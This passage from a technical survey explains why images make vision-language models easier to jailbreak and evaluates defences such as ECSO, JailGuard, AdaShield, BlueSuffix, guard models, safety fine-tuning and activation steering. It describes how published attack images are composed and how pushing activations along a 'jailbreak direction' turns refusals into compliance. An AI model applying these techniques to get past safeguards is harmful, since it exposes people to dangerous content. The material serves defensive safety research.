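Most of this change has nothing to do with safety, since it also reflects what the picture shows. To isolate the relevant part, they gathered harmful requests that the model had answered and others that it had refused. They averaged the vectors for each group, giving *μ*(answered) and *μ*(refused), and took the direction from one average to the other:

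*d* = (*μ*(answered) − *μ*(refused)) ÷ ‖*μ*(answered) − *μ*(refused)‖.

The "jailbreak-related shift" is the component of Δ*h* along *d*, given by Δ*h* · *d*. Dividing it by the length of Δ*h* gives a number between −1 and 1. For example, if *d* is (1, 0) and an image changes the vector by (3, 4), the shift is 3 and the length of Δ*h* is 5, so the result is 0.6. In the experiments, successful jailbreaks usually scored above 0.3 and harmless inputs below 0.1.

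Most of the work used LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other open models, the largest with 19 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues covered harmful pictures with different amounts of noise. Both the shift and the jailbreak success rate rose as the noise decreased and the harmful content became clearer. They also ranked five generated pictures for each request by how closely each one matched the request, and the closest matches produced the largest shifts and the most jailbreaks.

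Some of this agreement follows from the method, because the researchers defined *d* using the difference between successes and failures. Their interventions are better evidence. When they pushed the model's vectors along *d* for requests that LLaVA had refused, between 67.7 and 80.1 per cent of those requests became jailbreaks. Removing the shift reduced the jailbreak success rate, and the paper proposes a defence based on this. The direction therefore seems to influence whether the model refuses, rather than just correlate with refusal, at least in this model.

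Researchers disagree about how a picture causes this shift. According to the "safety perception failure" hypothesis, the picture makes it harder for the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues argue instead that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse. They found that harmful requests produced different vectors from harmless ones, even when the model answered the harmful requests. A simple classifier could sort the vectors from the middle and later layers almost perfectly into harmless, refused and answered requests. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality, so the model had evidently detected a problem.

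The two sides mostly studied different attacks. Supporters of the perception-failure explanation used requests whose harm appeared only in the picture, paired with text such as "Demonstrate how to perform this activity". Wei and colleagues object that these tests change the wording as well as adding a picture, so the new wording might cause the jailbreak. They add that abstract harms such as fraud are hard to recognise in a picture. Their main experiments avoid both problems by leaving the harmful request in the text. However, the model can then recognise the harm from the text alone, so the experiments provide less evidence about attacks in which only the picture shows the harm.

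Azulay and colleagues provide a little evidence on that case, from an analysis they describe as preliminary. They looked inside Qwen3-VL-8B as it processed pictures in which a harmless object had replaced a dangerous one. Words for the dangerous object remained likely in the intermediate layers, while the activity associated with refusal fell in the later ones. This suggests that the model recovered the hidden meaning but didn't refuse the request, which is what Wei's hypothesis would predict. Both explanations may be right for different attacks, since a model has to recover the hidden meaning before it can refuse the request.

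### Pixels are easier to optimise than words

The third proposed cause is that attackers can search for adversarial inputs more efficiently in images than in text. GCG has to test many token replacements at every step because the gradient only roughly predicts their effects. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3), and an attacker can change all of them slightly at once, using the gradient to predict the effects of such small changes much more accurately.

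The reasoning is sound, and Azulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single optimised image jailbroke a model on many different requests. But this explanation applies only to attackers who have the weights of the target model or a similar one. It doesn't explain why printed words or ciphers work, or why IDEATOR's attacker model needed no gradients.

Optimised pictures weren't clearly more effective in Wei's tests either. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, pictures made with a gradient method succeeded 76.1 per cent of the time, while ordinary generated pictures with printed keywords succeeded 84.9 per cent of the time. On InternVL-Chat-19B, the rates were 31.4 and 31.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because Wei and colleagues were testing a defence and may not have used the same requests for both kinds of picture. The ease of optimising pixels is a reason to worry about open models in particular,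 but it probably contributes little to the gap in the other experiments.

### Which part of the picture matters

If a harmless photograph rarely weakens newer models, something more specific about attack pictures must do so. Chen and colleagues compared several published attacks to identify it, and found that success depended heavily on the target model. In their tests, an attack called MML printed the request in mirror writing and told the target how to decode it. It succeeded on 96 per cent of requests against Gemma 3 4B and 81 per cent against GPT-4o, but only 2 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. FigStep never succeeded against GPT-4o but succeeded 73 per cent of the time against GLM-4.1V.

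Chen and colleagues examined one attack, CS-DJ, more closely. It arranges twelve small pictures in a grid. Three contain parts of the request in print, and the other nine are distractions. CS-DJ's inventors argued that this visual complexity distracts the model from safety. An early test on Gemma seemed to support this explanation, as the success rate rose from 2.9 per cent with one picture to 6.1 with four and 45.7 with twelve. Chen and colleagues then noticed that the smaller grids had failed because they left out the printed request.

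A corrected test kept the printed request and the grid of twelve spaces, and filled the other nine spaces with parts of one, three or nine pictures. The success rates were 46.0, 46.0 and 45.4 per cent on Gemma, and 18.5, 20.8 and 22.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-8B, where the rise was small enough to be due to chance. More varied distractions therefore had no detectable effect. The number of spaces in the grid might still matter, because no corrected test varied it.

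The next experiment varied how closely the distracting images related to the request. An image generator drew nine scenes to illustrate each harmful request. The researchers then paired each request with the scenes drawn for a different one. The text, layout, type of picture and measured visual detail stayed the same. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate fell from 23.2 to 11.3 per cent, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. None of the other four main targets showed a clear change. The figures for Claude are hard to interpret because its provider blocked a different share of requests in each condition.

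The drop on Qwen has two possible explanations. Related scenes may help the attack, perhaps by making the request seem to belong with the picture. Or the substituted scenes may hinder it, because they were also harmful. For example, if a chatbot must not say "green" or "red", surrounding a question about green with pictures of tomatoes might make it more cautious about colours in general.

An experiment using generated scenes that are both unrelated and harmless would decide between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not run it. They repeated the swap using only scenes from the same category of harm, and the success rate still fell, to 14.3 per cent, so a clash between categories can't explain the whole drop. In an exploratory analysis, requests were slightly less successful when the substituted scene strongly resembled the harm it was drawn for, but a comparison between categories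 was inconclusive. Off-topic harmful scenes may still make a model more cautious, but nobody has shown that they do.

The benefit of related pictures agrees with Wei's results on LLaVA, but it isn't the largest effect in the October experiments. On Gemma, two versions of the grid that differed mainly in their white borders and how the pictures were resized had success rates of 60 and 41 per cent. Blurring the distracting photographs raised the 41 per cent rate to 55, and replacing them with random noise raised it to 73, though neither change made the pictures more relevant to the request. Changing the other pictures made almost no difference to how much attention Gemma gave the printed words, and the researchers have no explanation for the differences in success rate.

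The sizes of all these effects also depend on the judge. Two automated judges differed by up to 18 percentage points on the same replies, and a person who labelled 250 replies agreed with the main judge on 80 per cent. For Qwen, the fact that the drop appeared in both versions of the swap is therefore stronger evidence than its exact size.

Attack pictures also have no simple visual feature that sets them apart. Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish them from ordinary web images by file size, which reflects how much detail a picture contains. When the test caught 80 per cent of the pictures from attack grids, it also flagged 67 per cent of the harmless ones.

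## Defences that check text and image together

In their January survey, Chen and colleagues propose checking text and pictures against each other, but they don't define such a defence. The canteen example gives one way to define it. Separate filters could not stop both Ana's peanut bar and Ben's prawn salad without also stopping a harmless meal. A cross-modal collaborative defence can stop the two dangerous meals and allow the two safe ones, because it checks the text and picture together.

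To put this exactly, suppose a defence gives each text *t* with picture *v* a suspicion score *s*(*t*, *v*). Two filters placed side by side can only produce scores of the form

*s*(*t*, *v*) = *g*(*a*(*t*), *b*(*v*)),

where *a* depends only on the text, *b* only on the picture, and *g* never falls when *a* or *b* rises. A collaborative defence is free of this restriction. Replacing the prawn salad with the peanut bar can raise the score of "Serve this to Ana" and lower the score of "Serve this to Ben".

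The definition concerns how a defence behaves rather than how it is built, so a network that receives both inputs but reacts only to alarming images counts as an image filter.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Side-by-side filters are still useful against attacks in which one part is harmful by itself. Suppose that a text filter and a picture filter each catch 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flag 1 per cent of legitimate requests, and that their errors are independent. If either filter may block a request, together they catch 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 per cent of attacks, and the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent. If both must flag a request before the system blocks it, they catch 0.95² = 90.25 per cent, with false alarms on 0.01² = 0.01 per cent. For 1,000 attacks and 100,000 legitimate requests, the expected numbers are:

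| Rule | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 50 | 1,000 |
| Either may block | 2.5 | 1,990 |
| Both must agree | 97.5 | 10 |

Attacks are rare in most products, so the last column often determines which rule is practical for a developer. If any detector can block a request on its own, the share of legitimate requests blocked also grows with each detector added. Five independent detectors would block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests.

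Independence is the weak point. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two filters' misses, the chance that both miss an attack is

0.05² + *ρ* × 0.05 × 0.95.

With *ρ* = 0.5 this is about 2.6 per cent, so the "either may block" rule misses about 26 attacks in 1,000 instead of 2.5. With *ρ* = 1 it misses 50, the same as one filter alone, and may still raise nearly twice as many false alarms as that filter.

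An attacker tries to push *ρ* towards 1 by looking for inputs that both filters miss. Splitting a harmful request into an innocent question and an innocent photograph produces such an input. Under the "both must agree" rule, the attack is easier because getting past either filter is enough.

### Turning the picture into words

The best-known defences that don't change the model's weights date from 2023 and 2024, and their inventors mostly tested them on small open models that were easy to jailbreak. Their success rates are therefore out of date, but newer defences still use the same ideas.

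Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from two observations in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They sent five models harmful typed requests with harmless, unnecessary pictures, and four of the five gave harmless replies only about 20 per cent of the time. Without the pictures, all five gave harmless replies nearly 100 per cent of the time. The models were also good at recognising their own harmful answers. Two of them correctly classified over 95 per cent of 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe, whether or not they could see the picture.

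Their method, ECSO, uses the same model for every step:

1. The model answers the request and picture as usual.
2. It then reads the request and its own answer, and decides whether the answer is harmful. If not, the user receives the answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the picture in words, with the user's question in front of it.
4. It answers the question again using the description in place of the picture, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

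Suppose the user of the chatbot that must not say "green" sends a photograph of a lawn and asks "What colour is this?" The model drafts "green" and should detect in step 2 that the draft breaks the rule. It then describes the photograph as a mown lawn, which makes the request text only, and its safety training covers text. The description must take the question into account, because a general caption may leave out what the user wants to know. In one of Gou's examples, the answer depended on where two elephants stood, and a caption written without the question didn't mention their positions.

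On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ECSO raised the share of harmless replies from 48.1 to 90.3 per cent when requests were printed in pictures, and from 48.8 to 86.4 per cent when the pictures combined printed words with a generated scene. (The ECSO paper gives starting averages of 31.7 and 32.1, but these don't match the rows of its table or the gains it reports.) The tests covered only eight of the 13 kinds of harm in the benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, because language models did badly on the other five even without pictures; ECSO can't restore a refusal that the language model never learnt.

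Gou and colleagues' results suggest that removing the picture accounts for only part of ECSO's improvement, although they consider it the key to the method. On the harmful typed requests, ECSO raised LLaVA's harmless rate by 71.3 points, to about 92 per cent. With the picture left in at step 4 and everything else unchanged, the rate was still 85.6 per cent. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the self-check, the description or the instruction to be ethical. Removing the picture made a larger difference on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the picture.

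False alarms were infrequent, occurring on 0 to 4.6 per cent of ordinary benchmark questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. They also do less harm than in most defences, because the user still gets an answer, though it is based on a description of the image.

ECSO is collaborative in the sense defined above, because the answer it checks depends on both text and picture. In principle it can catch all four kinds of cross-modal attack, provided the harm shows in the answer. If the canteen assistant replies "Approved" to Ana's peanut bar, the reply is the same as for a safe meal, so the danger can be detected only from the request and the picture. The model that writes the answer also checks it, with the picture still in its input, so an attacker with the model's weights could optimise one picture to produce both a harmful answer and a verdict that the answer is safe.

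Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, used a text-only model, such as Llama 3.1, instead of a vision-language model to judge the request before the target answered. They could also give the text-only model a caption of the picture. They report that this defence refused fewer harmless requests than others did. However, the text-only model has no information about the picture beyond the caption, which can omit the one detail that matters, as in the elephant example.

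### Comparing answers to altered copies

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that many attacks are fragile. An image whose pixels an attacker has optimised may stop working when it is rotated slightly, whereas a question about an ordinary photograph will usually get much the same answer after the same rotation.

JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input, eight in the main setting, and sends them all to the target. It can flip, crop, blur or mask pictures, and it can insert characters into text, swap in synonyms, or translate the text into another language and back. It then turns each answer into a vector and measures the similarity *S*ᵢⱼ between every pair of answers. Dividing each row of this table by its sum gives a distribution *Q*ᵢ, which describes how answer *i* relates to all the others. JailGuard flags the input if, for any pair of answers, the Kullback–Leibler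 divergence

*D*(*Q*ᵢ ‖ *Q*ⱼ) = Σₖ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) log(*Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*))

reaches a threshold, which was 0.025 for pictures on the model MiniGPT-4. It also flags the input if every answer is a refusal, because the answers would then all be alike.

For example, two of three copies of a doctored beach photograph might still make the chatbot say "green", while the third gets a remark about the sea. If the first two answers have a similarity of 1 and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, the largest divergence is about 1.14, far above the threshold. With an undoctored photograph, the third answer might have a similarity of 0.9 to the others, so the largest divergence is about 0.005 and the input passes.

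Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 items, including 15 types of attack. It classified 82.9 per cent of the picture inputs correctly, at least 12 points better than the existing detectors they compared, but still far from the 95 and 1 per cent in the arithmetic above. They report an accuracy of "over 80%" on harmless samples, so it could wrongly flag up to a fifth of them. They add that the settings depend on the target model and may not work on unfamiliar attacks. JailGuard also has to run the target model several times for each request, though four copies of the input worked almost as well as eight.

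JailGuard examines answers that depend on both text and picture, but it measures how stable they are, not how harmful. It is well suited to detecting optimised pixels, and may also catch printed words if some of the alterations make them unreadable. But a picture of a lawn still shows a lawn after blurring or flipping, so the chatbot will say "green" every time and JailGuard will not flag the input. The same applies to a photograph that makes a request look innocent. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *BlueSuffix* that JailGuard also relies heavily on the target's own safety training. A target that complied with every altered copy would give consistent answers, so JailGuard would not flag the attack.

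### Adding a warning and cleaning the inputs

The simplest way to make a model consider text and image together is to tell it to do so. AdaShield (2024) does this by putting a warning before the user's request. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), the warning tells the model to check both the image and the instruction for unsafe intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally.

The static version of AdaShield uses a single human-written warning. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes an improved, adaptive version, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the warning using a small set of harmful requests and builds a pool of warnings for different kinds of attack. When a request arrives, the program picks the most suitable warning. If the request doesn't resemble any known attack closely enough, the program can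 leave the warning out to avoid needless refusals.

Guo and colleagues reproduce these attack success rates, in per cent, from the original AdaShield paper, without and then with the adaptive warning:

| Target | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.5 → 10.5 | 75.8 → 15.2 |
| CogVLM | 85.2 → 0.0 | 83.6 → 1.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 95.7 → 0.0 | 65.8 → 0.0 |

*MMJ-Bench* (2024) separately found a large effect as well. On MM-SafetyBench, the adaptive warnings cut the average attack success rate across six models from 22.2 per cent to 2.0 per cent. The static warning, a single handwritten paragraph, cut it to 3.5 per cent, so the elaborate rewriting lowered the rate by only another 1.5 points.

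These results look less impressive because Guo and colleagues found that models given the static warning often refused even to describe a safe picture. The team also told models to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry". This gives no protection, but it scored well on InternVL-2 because the test checked for stock refusals and counted the apology as one.

AdaShield could in principle catch any of the four kinds of attack, since the model receives the warning together with the text and the picture. But the adaptive version is likely to skip the warning for the requests that most need a joint check, because those requests, such as a question about the colour of a lawn, don't resemble any known attack.

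BlueSuffix, the method of Zhao and colleagues, tries to disarm an attack before it reaches the model. It has three parts. An image purifier adds random noise to the picture over many steps,

*x*ₛ = √*α*ₛ *x*ₛ₋₁ + √(1 − *α*ₛ) *ε*,

where *ε* is fresh noise and *α*ₛ sets how much of the old picture remains. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then removes the noise and in doing so wipes out most of an attacker's fine adjustments. Meanwhile a language model rewrites the user's text in more detail without changing its meaning. Finally, a small GPT-2 model adds a suffix, a short hint that should help the target recognise a harmful request. It learnt to write these by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the target's reply was harmless and 0 when it was harmful.

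Against four attacks that optimise only the text or only the picture, BlueSuffix cut the success rate to zero on every model tested. The hardest test was BAP, which changes both. On LLaVA, BAP succeeded 61.0 per cent of the time without a defence and 4.7 per cent with BlueSuffix. The image purifier plus an ordinary safety prompt brought it down to 11.8 per cent. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same combination reduced the success rate from about 41 per cent to between 2 and 3 per cent, leaving little for the suffix to improve. Cleaning the text sometimes produced a stronger jailbreak than the original request.

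When in use, the suffix generator receives only the rewritten text, although Zhao and colleagues present it as the part that uses cross-modal information. Pictures affected it only during training, through the rewards, so it would write the same kind of hint for "What colour is this?" whether the picture showed a lawn or a bus.

As evidence that the suffix makes use of both channels, they estimated the mutual information between the inputs and the target's output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Adding the suffix to the image and text raised it from 4.37 to 4.47. But for any image *V*, text *T*, suffix *X* and output *Y*,

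*I*(*V*, *T*, *X*; *Y*) = *I*(*V*, *T*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *V*, *T*),

and the last term can't be negative. Apart from errors in the estimate, adding any suffix at all, even a random one, leaves the total the same or raises it. BlueSuffix is better described as two cleaners and a reminder, with any joint judgement left to the target.

BlueSuffix did little harm to ordinary use in Zhao's test. LLaVA answered 78.0 per cent of 500 harmless prompts properly with it, compared with 81.6 per cent without it. But the prompts came from a text-only collection and were each paired with a harmless picture, so the test gives little evidence about questions that depend on details in the picture, which the purifier might blur. Zhao and colleagues also tested one attack, adapted in one way, against the defence. They ran BAP again on prompts that BlueSuffix had already cleaned, and its success rate rose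 only from 4.65 to 5.64 per cent.

The benchmarks leave a larger gap. Guo and colleagues sorted the items in four common collections, including FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, by whether the text and the picture were each safe. Every harmful item had an unsafe text, an unsafe picture or both, and their scheme treats a safe text with a safe picture as a request the model should answer. A perfect text filter and a perfect picture filter, each able to block a request, would therefore get full marks on all four collections. A very high score on them doesn't show that a defence would pass the canteen test.

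### Guard models that read both

A multimodal guard model is usually a vision-language model trained to judge whether content is safe instead of responding to it. Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4, the successor to Llama Guard 3 Vision, as a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta cut down from Llama 4 Scout and fine-tuned to classify multilingual text and prompts that mix text and images.

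Newer guards write out their reasoning before they decide. GuardReasoner-VL, built on Qwen2.5-VL, was trained on 123,000 examples containing 631,000 reasoning steps, and then with reinforcement learning. ShieldVLM comes closest to addressing the lawn problem. According to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), its developers trained it on 4,200 examples to detect "multimodal implicit toxicity" by analysing text and picture together. By August 2026, *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) could compare ten multimodal guards, including ProGuard, SafeGuard-VL and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-CS. That total counts a guard twice if it was available in two sizes.

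 These guards have between 3 and 12 billion parameters.

Scores for the older guards are poor in one respect. *SingGuard* (2026) reports a test in which guards received pictures without any text. It uses the F1 score,

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged pictures that are harmful and *R* the share of harmful pictures that the guard flags. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 on weapons and 0.19 on violence. Even if it never raised a false alarm, 0.0025 would mean that it caught about one weapon picture in 800. SafeGuard-VL scored 0.90 and 0.87. Part of the difference may be a matter of rules, since a guard built to moderate conversations could reasonably let a bare photograph of a gun pass.

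Hateful memes were the hardest category, with no guard scoring above 0.87. To recognise a hateful meme, a guard has to combine the printed words with the scene and with knowledge of the group being attacked. Memes therefore test whether a guard can read text and image together better than the weapons category does, although a meme's words and scene are in a single picture.

In principle, a guard that reads both inputs can catch every kind of cross-modal attack and pass the canteen test. To do so, it must be trained on texts and images that are harmless alone but harmful together, and on the same texts and images in harmless combinations. It must also be able to interpret the request as well as the target model can. A guard with 4 billion parameters may fail to decode a visual cipher that a much larger target can decode. Checking the target's reply as well would help, because the reply to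 a cipher is often in plain words.

False alarms need separate tests. *Omni-UBench* (2026) pairs harmless pictures with harmless text to test which guards wrongly flag them. *SafeAtlas-VL* sets a different threshold for its own guard's risk scores on each benchmark, which a developer who needs one threshold for all traffic cannot do. Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* presents an attack that makes guards classify safe inputs as unsafe, which could block legitimate users. Under the "either may block" rule, the attack succeeds if just one detector misclassifies the input.

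### Can text and picture verify each other?

The survey proposes using the text and image to check each other's legitimacy, as well as reading them together. This requires deciding what counts as disagreement between them.

A defence could turn the text and the picture into vectors, as CLIP does, and flag pairs whose content differs too much. This could also flag harmless requests, because people often attach a picture to show something their words don't mention. For example, someone may send a photograph of a Japanese road sign and ask "What does this say?", or send a picture of an empty shelf and ask where the milk is. Zhao and colleagues say that CIDER, an earlier defence based on the similarity between text and picture, made models worse at harmless tasks.

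The text and image in a harmful pair can match perfectly. For example, "Serve this peanut bar to Ana" fits a picture of a peanut bar. The attacks on LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-8B worked better when the pictures matched the request, so a rule that blocked mismatches would have let the more effective attacks through.

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) introduces FlowGuard, which compares the model's predictions from text and picture together with its predictions from each alone. The method assumes that harmless text and pictures support the same concepts, whereas an attack makes the joint prediction diverge from one or both of the separate ones. This could plausibly expose a doctored picture. But harmless questions about pictures often change the prediction too. "What colour is this?" suggests no particular colour by itself, but with a photograph of a red bus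 the answer becomes "red". The method therefore has to tell a normal change from a suspicious one. The lawn and bus requests would make a good test, because they have the same form and only one breaks the rule.

A further difficulty arises when one person supplies both channels, as in an ordinary jailbreak. By Bayes' rule, finding that text and picture agree multiplies the odds of an attack by

*P*(agree | attack) ÷ *P*(agree | legitimate).

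A match between text and image is reassuring only if it is less common in attacks than in legitimate requests, which means that attackers must find it harder than honest users to produce one. An attacker with an image generator can produce one in seconds. Suppose text and image match in 80 per cent of legitimate requests and in every attack. A match is then 1.25 times as likely in an attack as in a legitimate request, so seeing one makes an attack slightly more likely. A rule that blocks mismatches would stop a fifth of the legitimate requests and no attacks.

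Comparing text and image works better against prompt injection, where the attacker usually controls only one of them. If a user asks for a summary of a recipe and the picture on the web page contains an order to forward the user's mail, the system can check the picture against the request. The check runs only in that direction, because the user has an authority that the web page lacks, and the picture should never be able to overrule the user's request.

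A defence against jailbreaks would do better to assess what a user could do with an answer to the text and picture together. Even a perfect reading of both can't always show whether the answer would enable harm. If someone sends a photograph of a front door and asks how to open it, neither the question nor the photograph shows whose door it is.

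## Defences built into the model

A developer who has the weights of a vision-language model can change the model itself instead of putting checks around it. One way is to train it further on examples of what to refuse. The other, called steering, edits the vectors inside the model while it processes a request, without changing the weights.

### Training on harmful and harmless pairs

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, first measured how ordinary vision training affects refusals. They gave 200 unsafe questions, as text without pictures, to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model it is built on. Vicuna answered 9.5 per cent of them and LLaVA 26.5 per cent. Some of LLaVA's training data was harmful, but retraining without the harmful examples the researchers found only lowered its figure to 22.5 per cent. Vision training had apparently weakened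 the model's refusals, even for text.

VLGuard is a training set of 2,000 pictures, 977 of them harmful. A version of GPT-4 that reads images wrote the instructions and model answers. Each harmful picture comes with one instruction and an answer explaining what is wrong. Each harmless picture comes with two instructions, one to follow and one to refuse, so the model can't learn to refuse or comply based on the picture alone. Fine-tuning LLaVA on this set and 5,000 ordinary examples took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors. The success rate of the FigStep attack fell from 90.4 per cent to zero.

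The ordinary examples were essential for limiting over-refusal, which the researchers tested with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The original LLaVA answered 91.2 per cent of them, but only 41.6 per cent after training on VLGuard alone. Adding the ordinary examples raised this to 80.8 per cent, and text-only examples worked just as well. For comparison, Vicuna answered 74.0 per cent.

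When Zong's team left all the privacy examples out of the VLGuard training data, the trained model still refused every harmful privacy picture in the test. But *Safety Mirage* (2025) warns that safety fine-tuning can teach a model to react to superficial patterns in the text. Attackers could get past such a model by changing one word, and it also refused harmless requests.

VLGuard is also limited because all its harmful examples contain a harmful picture or a harmful instruction. A model could learn them all without learning to catch a case like Ana's peanut bar, where neither the picture nor the instruction is harmful on its own.

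### Whether text alone is enough

Pictures with matching instructions and answers are expensive to collect, and each new kind of input, such as sound or video, multiplies the combinations to cover. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that developers can do without this data, because every request goes through the language model, whatever its form. If text-only training stops the model from writing harmful answers, the training should also work when the request comes as a picture.

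Their training method is a form of unlearning, which here means pushing the model away from harmful answers. It changes only the language model and minimises

−0.5 *L*(harm) + *L*(refuse) + *L*(keep).

*L*(harm) is minus the logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer to a harmful request. The loss subtracts this term, so training makes that answer less likely. *L*(refuse) is the same quantity for a refusal, which training makes more likely. *L*(keep) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' outputs on ordinary questions, and it discourages other changes.

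The team compared this with training on pictures. One picture set was FigStep and the other was drawn from JailBreakV-28K, which covers many kinds of attack. The tests were a separate part of JailBreakV and Jailbreak in Pieces, a collection that divides harmful requests between picture and text. The table gives success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent, with the guard model Llama Guard as judge:

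| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning on JailBreakV | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with pictures adds no benefit and takes six times as much computation. Their result for text is impressive, but the comparison is uneven because the text came from a broad collection of harmful questions, while the pictures came from FigStep, a small set showing only printed words. Fine-tuning on the broader JailBreakV pictures nearly matched text unlearning. It did better on the JailBreakV test when responses were scored by checking for stock refusals (0.0 against 5.1 per cent), though its training and test examples came from the same collection.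 The study did not test unlearning on the broader pictures. The results better support the paper's more modest conclusion that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data include pictures.

Zong and colleagues had found the opposite. They fine-tuned LLaVA on a text-only safety dataset, using the same 5,000 ordinary examples as before, and compared the result with VLGuard training. An attack counted as a success unless the reply contained a stock refusal:

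| Test (success rate, per cent) | Original | Text-only training | VLGuard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful typed requests | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless picture, harmful instruction | 87.5 | 85.1 | 0.9 |
| Harmful picture | 72.6 | 56.6 | 0.2 |
| FigStep | 90.4 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

The middle two rows favour VLGuard because their test items came from the same process as its training data. FigStep came from a different process, and text-only training had little effect on it.

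Both findings may be right, because the two teams trained differently. Zong's text-only model learnt to produce refusals, whereas Chakraborty's also learnt to avoid harmful answers. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned to refuse will continue a harmful answer once it has started one, while a model trained by unlearning can still abandon it, but they support this with a single printed example. Neither team compared the two methods using the same training text and image tests, which would settle the question.

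*VLSBench* (2024) reports that in many benchmarks the text reveals what is dangerous in the picture. Text-only fine-tuning does as well as image-text training on those benchmarks, but worse on a new one without such leaks. One prompt in Chakraborty's paper asks how to get "the objects in the image" onto a plane undetected, which sounds criminal whatever the objects are. But the unlearned model identified the drug pipes in the picture when it refused, so it was not relying on the words alone. *VLSBench* tested fine-tuning, so its results weaken the case for text-only fine-tuning more than the case for text-only unlearning.

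Unlearning on text seems most promising where the harm shows in the answer. For example, it could make a chatbot less likely to say "green", whether or not the question came with a lawn. Training the canteen assistant to avoid "Approved" would not work, because that is the correct answer to nearly every request. Its training data would have to include Ana's name with both meals.

Text unlearning left LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures unchanged, at about 68 per cent. The quality score of its answers to ordinary text questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31, although a newer LLaVA's score fell only from 1.25 to 1.20. Chakraborty's measures of usefulness do not include over-refusal, a serious omission for a method that pushes a model away from so many answers.

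### Directions and subspaces

Steering relies on the geometry of the model's internal vectors. These have thousands of numbers each, but two are enough to show the idea. Take the vector *h* = (2, 1) and a direction that points diagonally upwards, *u* = (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1. The amount of *h* along *u* is *h* · *u* = 3/√2. Projecting *h* onto the direction keeps only that part:

(*h* · *u*)*u* = (1.5, 1.5).

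Projecting *h* away from the direction subtracts it:

*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* = (0.5, −0.5).

The two results add up to the original vector. If the diagonal marks the difference between refusing a harmful request and answering it, projecting away from the diagonal removes that difference and keeps the rest. It also removes anything harmless that the model stores along the diagonal, so steering can make ordinary answers worse.

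A subspace contains every combination of a set of directions. Two directions in a three-dimensional space, for example, make a plane. If the columns of a matrix *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

*h*′ = (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)*h*

projects *h* away from all of them at once, where *I* is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. A larger subspace may catch more kinds of attack, but it also removes more of what the model needs for its normal work.

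### Undoing the picture's effect on refusal

The defence that Wei and colleagues built on their jailbreak direction, *d*, uses one direction per layer. They call it JRS-Rem. For each request it runs the model's first pass both with and without the picture to measure the shift along *d*. If this shift, *s*, exceeds a fifth of the picture's total effect, JRS-Rem changes the vector just before the answer begins:

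*h*′ = *h* − *s* *d*.

Since *s* is the difference between *h* · *d* with the picture and without it, *h*′ · *d* equals the value of *h* · *d* for the text alone. This removes the picture's effect along the jailbreak direction while keeping the other information from the picture. Fifty successful and fifty refused requests were enough to compute *d*.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wei's team compared JRS-Rem with two external checks. The attacks paired each of the 750 harmful requests in HADES with a generated scene and printed keywords. ScienceQA and MM-Vet test ordinary ability, so higher scores are better.

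| Defence | HADES attacks (per cent) | MM-SafetyBench attacks (per cent) | ScienceQA score | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 32.1 |
| AdaShield, static warning | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.5 | 27.3 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 57.8 | 30.1 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 64.0 | 31.6 |

The comparison is a little unfair to ECSO because Wei and colleagues left out its self-check, so it replaced the picture with a description for every request, including harmless ones. No similar omission explains AdaShield's 24.5-point loss on ScienceQA. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the HADES rate at 84.2 per cent, which is good evidence that the direction *d* matters and that JRS-Rem isn't simply disrupting the model.

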